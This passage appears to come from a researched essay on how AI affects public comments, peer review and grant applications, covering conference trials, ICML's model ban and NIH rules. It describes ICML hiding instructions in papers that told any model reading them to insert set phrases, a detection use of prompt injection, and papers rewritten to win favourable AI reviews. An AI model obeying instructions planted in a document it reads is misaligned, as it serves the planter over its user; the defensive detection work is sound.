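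AI could also weaken the public's reasons to take part. Broughel compares public comments to the used cars in George Akerlof's "market for lemons" model. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones will pay only an average price, so owners of good cars stop selling, and the average car gets worse. Polished, technical comments used to be hard to produce, so they signaled that the sender had something at stake and knew the subject. When anyone can produce one easily, agencies may discount them all.

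This could drive out a good comment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a filter manufacturer would spend $5,000 on a comment about foundry dust, and that a better rule would be worth $20,000 to it. If the comment has a 40% chance of improving the rule, its expected value is $8,000, so the firm writes it. If many similar-looking comments make officials read less carefully, the chance might fall to 20%. The expected value is then $4,000, so the firm doesn't write it. With fewer good comments to find, officials have less reason to read carefully, and the chance falls again.

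This comparison has limits. Car buyers can walk away from the market, but an agency has a legal duty to answer significant comments, however many poor ones it receives. Officials can also check a comment's data in a way they can't check its polish. And AI lowers the firm's own costs. If the firm now needs only $3,000 to prepare its comment, it will still write when the expected value is $4,000. Broughel's argument is strongest where the main cost of a comment is collecting facts, because a chatbot doesn't reduce that cost much.

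Broughel acknowledges that the old system also had faults. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner has described how well-resourced groups can overwhelm an agency with technical material that others can't afford to answer. Chatbots could let residents answer more of that material, or let many more groups produce it.

In a note published with Broughel's essay, Caputo agrees that agencies need the right incentives and that legal reform is probably necessary. But he thinks AI could create some of those incentives, because Congress, courts and the public could use it to oversee agencies directly. The remaining disagreement is about how much these outsiders could discover.

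They could learn a fair amount from public records alone. A journalist could have a model compare every comment on the foundry rule with the EPA's replies and list the points that received no answer. If the resident's point about Tuesday nights were on the list, the resident would have something to show a court, and officials who expected such checks would have a reason to be thorough. But the comparison wouldn't show whether the agency had decided before the comments arrived. AI may therefore be better at exposing missing answers than insincere ones, so a good part of Broughel's objection still applies.

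### The Administrative Conference's inquiry

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) is a federal body that studies agency procedures and recommends improvements. In April 2026 it sought consultants for a project on how agencies process public comments, according to Notice & Comment's *ACUS Update* (2026). The project covers how agencies receive comments, share them with staff and the public, analyse them and write responses. It also covers how agencies use contractors, and how they buy and use AI and other tools at each stage.

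In October the conference asked for public comments on the same subject by 28 December 2026 (PRIA, *Gov Wants Tips on Faster App Decisions*, 2026). An earlier inquiry, which closed to comments in June, covered agencies' first decisions on applications for benefits, loans, grants and licences (ACUS, 2026). That inquiry matters to far more petitioners than rulemaking does, because a claimant can lose an income if an agency misreads their application.

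The description of the comment project focuses on agencies' tools and doesn't mention commenters' tools. Researchers could still study both when they look at how agencies receive comments, for example by asking whether staff handle AI-written letters differently. The consultants' report will go to a meeting of the full conference in December 2027 or June 2028. Agencies will be free to ignore any recommendations that follow.

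## Field trials and rules that change how models are used

The best tests of remedies come from scientific conferences, where organisers can assign papers and reviewers at random and compare the results. Each remedy has to match the problem. For example, limiting the number of applications doesn't make the remaining ones more varied, and a panel of different models can still leave out details such as the resident's Tuesday nights.

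### Recovering lost detail

At ICLR 2025, the organisers used language models to give reviewers feedback instead of writing reviews for them. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which randomly selected about half of the conference's 44,831 reviews for feedback. A system of five linked models looked for vague criticisms, questions already answered in the paper, and unprofessional remarks. It sent suggestions privately to the reviewer, who could ignore them. One reviewer had asked, "How is the performance on Llama?" The system pointed to a table that seemed to contain the answer, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about a newer version of Llama on a particular dataset.

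Of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, 26.6% changed afterwards, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group. Reviewers who chose to revise added an average of 80 words, but the average increase for everyone selected for feedback was 14 words relative to everyone else. Thakkar and colleagues also picked 100 reviews whose reviewers had adopted most of the suggestions. In a blind comparison of the versions before and after revision, researchers preferred the later one 89% of the time.

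The feedback cost about 50 cents a review and had no clear effect on acceptance rates (32.3% versus 30.8%). Thakkar and colleagues didn't measure whether reviews became more alike, but they instructed the system not to propose new criticisms, which should limit that risk.

A smaller pilot used a similar tool, REVAS, which flagged 209 comments in 120 reviews for computational linguistics conferences. ACL Rolling Review's *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* (2026) reports that the reviews improved after editing, but the tool itself measured the improvement. Before the ICML 2026 deadline, the conference offered authors similar help, with private feedback from a Google tool on about 4,500 papers.

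Before the resident beside the foundry submits her comment, an agency could similarly ask her on which days the dust appears. Answering would take her a few more minutes, and the agency would need to let people who find writing difficult skip the question.

A **structured form** would put such questions to everyone: what happened, where, when, how often, and which part of the rule it concerns. The resident's "Tuesday nights" would then have its own field, which staff could search without relying on a summary. Forms would also make reworded campaign letters easier to handle, because most of their senders would have nothing specific to enter under "what have you seen?"

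But designers can only include questions they think of. The foundry owner's worry about scrap-metal thieves would fit none of these fields, so the form would need a space for free text, and a summary of that text could still leave the worry out. The agency pays for the design once, while petitioners spend time on the form whenever they use it. Short factual questions may suit someone writing in a second language better than a blank page. But before chatbots could help, official forms seem to have discouraged many people from making financial complaints. Accepting answers by phone, in other languages or with a chatbot's help would make forms less of a burden. The conference trials didn't compare forms with free text, so the case for forms depends on this reasoning.

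An agency can also have people **read a random sample of full letters** to find out how much its model loses. Suppose the model drops an important fact from 5% of letters. The chance that a sample of 60 letters contains no such mistake is

0.95⁶⁰ = 0.046

so the readers have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. This barely depends on whether the agency received 5,000 letters or 500,000. At ten minutes a letter, the check takes ten hours. If the model drops a fact from only one letter in a thousand, the same confidence requires about 3,000 letters and 500 hours.

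Sampling tests the model but rarely helps an individual petitioner, whose letter is unlikely to be in the sample. People who read the sampled letters should also write down each letter's main facts before they see the summary, since officials who started from a consultation tool's labels tended to keep those labels. The agency bears nearly all the cost. It could take an extra sample of translated or dictated letters to check whether the model's summaries leave out more from those.

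### Adding AI reviews without replacing people

A conference can avoid making reviews more alike by adding an AI review and keeping all the human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AAAI-26 conference did this for 22,977 papers. Each paper received one clearly labelled AI review, without a score, alongside at least two human reviews. The system examined each paper in five stages, which included checking its correctness and its evaluation methods. It could run code and search the literature, and then it criticised and revised its own draft. It finished all the reviews in less than a day, at under a dollar a paper.

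Using a scale from −2 to 2, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews higher than human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest advantages were in finding technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points the respondents hadn't considered (0.61). But they also thought the AI reviews gave more weight to minor issues and contained more technical errors of their own. Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review found problems a person would have had trouble catching, and 49.4% agreed that it missed points a person would probably have caught.

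These opinions come from a self-selected group who knew which reviews the AI system wrote. Only 575 responses came from authors rating an AI review, so they cover at most 2.5% of the papers. In a separate test, the system caught more errors planted in published papers than a model with a simple prompt did, but this doesn't show how it compares with a human reviewer.

Every paper got an AI review, so there was no control group to show whether the reviews changed decisions. Of the committee members who responded, 13.8% said the AI review had changed their view of the paper. Those changes could matter if they went in the same direction, which is possible because one system reviewed the entire conference. If it misunderstood a common method, every paper using that method could face the same mistaken criticism.

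A 2026 NeurIPS experiment has the control group that AAAI lacked. For each paper, the organisers randomly assign participating reviewers to work without a model, with a model they can use freely, or with a model and structured guidance. The area chairs who assess the reviews don't know which condition each review came from, and the conference records every exchange with the model. The experiment could therefore show whether help from a model is useful and which kinds of help are.

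EMNLP, a conference on language processing, has a more limited study. The University of Texas at Austin's *Study Details* (2026) describes a voluntary, anonymous questionnaire about the usefulness and accuracy of AI-written reviews. No results from either conference seem to be public yet.

### Why a second model adds less than it seems

An office could also get more varied readings by running several different models. Suppose each of two models has a 20% chance of leaving the Tuesday nights out of its summary. If they err independently, both leave them out only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). But models tend to make the same mistakes. If the second model leaves them out in 60% of the cases where the first does, both leave them out 12% of the time (0.2 × 0.6).

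Adding models to a panel brings diminishing returns. If the errors in their scores have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models reduces the standard deviation of the error by 23%, and no number of models can reduce it by more than 29%. In tests on résumés and checklists, panels also reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it.

Petitioners face no extra work, but the office must pay for the extra models and for staff to resolve their disagreements. The staff time may be expensive even if the models are cheap. If two models disagree about 20% of 10,000 comments, someone has to read 2,000 comments. Comparing models is a sensible way to choose which comments need human attention, but it can't detect mistakes that both models make.

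### How ICML's ban on models held up

ICML 2026 tried to protect independent judgement by limiting what reviewers could ask a language model to do. Its conservative policy banned reviewers from using one. Its permissive policy let them use a model to understand a paper, find related work and polish their own writing, but not to summarise the paper or list its strengths and weaknesses. Authors could insist on the conservative policy, and did so for 29% of papers.

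Kim and colleagues tested the difference between the two policies on papers whose authors allowed either one. They moved a random tenth of these papers to the conservative policy. The conference accepted 27.0% of the 1,686 papers they moved and 26.5% of the 15,191 they didn't. They also randomly assigned reviewers to a policy and compared scores on 940 papers reviewed under both. The scores differed by 0.002 points on a six-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.067 to 0.071.

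Many reviewers ignored the ban, though, and estimates of how many vary widely:

| Sign of model use | Conservative policy | Permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who reported using a model | 22.5% | 91.5% |
| Reviews that Pangram classed as AI-written or mixed | 51.8% | 64.6% |
| Reviews caught by hidden instructions | 1.5% | 2.9% |

The first row comes from an anonymous survey of volunteers and the second from a sample of reviews by the randomly assigned reviewers. Pangram may have flagged some reviews whose writers used only a grammar checker, which the ban allowed.

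These figures affect how much the trial can say about models. If a policy changes scores only by changing who uses a model, the effect of using one is the policy's effect divided by the share of reviews that switched. According to Pangram, about 13% switched, so the top of the confidence interval allows an effect of

0.071 / 0.128 = 0.55 points

According to the survey, 69% switched, which gives only 0.10 points by the same calculation. A moderate effect is still possible if Pangram is more accurate than the survey. The trial also averaged over all papers, so it can't show whether reviewers who use a model favour papers written with one.

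The conference caught some violations by hiding instructions in the papers it sent to reviewers. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, explain that the instructions told any model reading the file to include in its review two phrases drawn at random from a list of 170,000. They put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at 1 in 10,000. The method mainly catches reviewers who upload the paper and paste the model's answer into their review.

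The conference deleted 795 reviews flagged for model use, written by 506 people who had agreed not to use a model. It also rejected 497 papers linked to 398 of these reviewers, who had to review because they were also authors. The 506 were about 5% of the reviewers under the ban, far below the 22.5% who admitted using a model in a survey that excluded people already caught.

Enforcement therefore fell mostly on careless rule-breakers, and their co-authors lost papers too. Some area chairs had to find replacement reviewers. Reviewers who admitted questionable use often blamed their workload or said they were unsure of the limits. Assigning each reviewer fewer papers might prevent some of this, but the conference would need more reviewers.

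### Rules for people who write with models

NIH has restricted AI use by both applicants and reviewers. NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025) says from 25 September 2025 the agency won't consider applications "substantially developed by AI". It also reminds reviewers that they are not allowed to use AI for their critiques. According to the University of Rochester, if NIH detects AI use after making an award, it may refer the case for a research misconduct ruling.

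Universities have to turn NIH's rule into a statement that applicants can sign. UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications* requires lead investigators to certify that the application contains their own ideas and that AI didn't substantially develop any section. Qian and colleagues note that NSF instead encourages applicants to disclose their use of AI. Their funding data are too early to show whether NIH's rule has made proposals more original.

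It is hard to say where help becomes substantial development. One applicant might work out an experiment in Portuguese and have a chatbot translate the plan, while another might ask a chatbot to design the experiment. Both applications could contain the same amount of model-written text.

NeurIPS (2026) describes how the conference enforced a similar rule for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting results. Authors could use AI only for copy-editing and similar minor changes. The organisers relied mainly on Pangram scores to reject 178 papers (18.4% of submissions), normally without appeal. For another 123 papers, they asked authors for evidence, such as a version history showing that the ideas came before the AI edits.

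The organisers classed translation as borderline but acceptable. Pangram flagged none of the translated passages in their test, but the test used only ten source passages. Even if Pangram wrongly flagged 26% of translated passages, it would have about a 5% chance of flagging none in ten (0.74¹⁰). High thresholds for whole papers reduce the risk, but an author usually translates the entire paper with the same tool, so false flags could recur throughout.

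This kind of rule is hardest on people who write in a second language and people who dictate because of a disability and have a model tidy the transcript. They are more likely to need a model's help and may not have kept earlier drafts. For a public agency, refusing to read AI-written comments would also conflict with its duty to answer significant comments.

### Limiting the number of submissions

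*Fighting Fire with Fire*, an article about AI in peer review, cites estimates that language models raise researchers' output of papers by 24–89%, depending on the field and the author's background. In response to high volume, NIH accepts no more than six applications a year from each investigator. The limit doesn't apply to training or conference grants, according to Ohio State University.

The effect of a cap depends on whether a few researchers or many send the extra applications. Suppose 990 researchers each send two applications a year and ten use models to send 40 each, for a total of 2,380. A cap of six per researcher per year reduces the total by 14%, to 2,040. But if all 1,000 researchers use models to send four each, the total is 4,000 and the cap removes none.

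A cap on applications can also restore some of the signal that submitting a proposal gave before proposals became easy to write. A researcher with ten ideas who can submit only six will probably choose the ones she thinks are best. But reviewers learn nothing from the cap about someone who would have applied only twice, and it penalises researchers who have more than six good projects.

ICML has a different rule for authors who submit many small variations on one idea. They must treat their other submissions as earlier work, and related papers must cite and discuss one another. This makes splitting up a project less rewarding without limiting authors who have several distinct results.

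Neither approach would help much with consumer complaints if the increase comes from people complaining for the first time. A cap could even shut out someone whose bank keeps making mistakes. The conference trials don't show how a cap affects the quality or variety of what remains.

### Letting outsiders check the model

The disclosure that Aida proposes could help petitioners discover that an office's model treats them badly. The resident would learn very little from a general statement that AI assisted the staff. With the exact prompt and access to the same model, she could run her letter through it several times and check whether the output still mentions Tuesday nights. A researcher could do the same with thousands of letters, changing only their style.

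Agencies would need staff time to keep records and prepare them for publication. Publishing a scoring prompt would also let campaigns revise their comments to score well on it, much as Baumann and colleagues had papers rewritten to get more favourable AI reviews. An agency could reduce this risk by publishing its prompts after comments close, though regular commenters could still use them next time.

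Disclosure rules for petitioners depend more on the petitioners' honesty. In 2026, ICLR required authors and reviewers to disclose their use of language models and said it would reject papers with extensive undisclosed use. A person who needs a model for translation may worry that admitting it will count against her. Recruiters in the Dutch cover-letter experiment didn't mark labelled letters down on average, but an office could avoid that risk by withholding disclosures from the decision-maker.

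### Making small scoring differences matter less

A funder with more good proposals than grants can use **random selection among the qualified**. Suppose 300 proposals are sound and there is money for 100. If the funder ranks them, a few hundredths of a point from a favoured writing style could move a proposal from 101st place to 100th and raise its chance of funding from zero to 100%. In a lottery among the sound proposals, a small scoring advantage matters only at the threshold for soundness, where it raises the chance from zero to 33%.

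A lottery also prevents one evaluator's quirk from excluding a qualified applicant year after year. Someone who enters four such lotteries, each with a one-in-three chance of winning, has about a 20% chance of losing them all ((2/3)⁴), whereas a model that consistently ranks her just below the cut-off would exclude her every time. The lottery doesn't help if the model wrongly rates her proposal as unsound.

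This hurts the strongest applicants, who would no longer be almost certain of a grant. The funder may also get weaker projects if its ranking contained useful information. It could limit both problems by funding the best 50 outright and drawing the other 50 at random from the rest. An easy entry requirement might attract even more applications, in which case the funder may also need to cap them.

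Lotteries are unsuitable where everyone who qualifies should succeed. A benefits office shouldn't draw lots among valid claims, and an agency can't choose at random which significant comments to answer.

**Interviews and work samples** can provide some of the evidence of ability that letters no longer do. Interviewing 500 applicants for half an hour each would take 250 hours of staff time and as much of the applicants' time. Interviewing only the top 50 would take a tenth as long, but a model's scores might decide who reached that stage. Unpaid work samples are harder for people with jobs or children, and live interviews can disadvantage people who have speech impairments or are working in a second language. Employers can offer a choice of formats, pay for longer tasks and let applicants use the tools they would have at work.

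Checking a fact takes much less work. An EPA employee could phone the resident, confirm that she sent the letter, and ask for the photographs of her windowsill.
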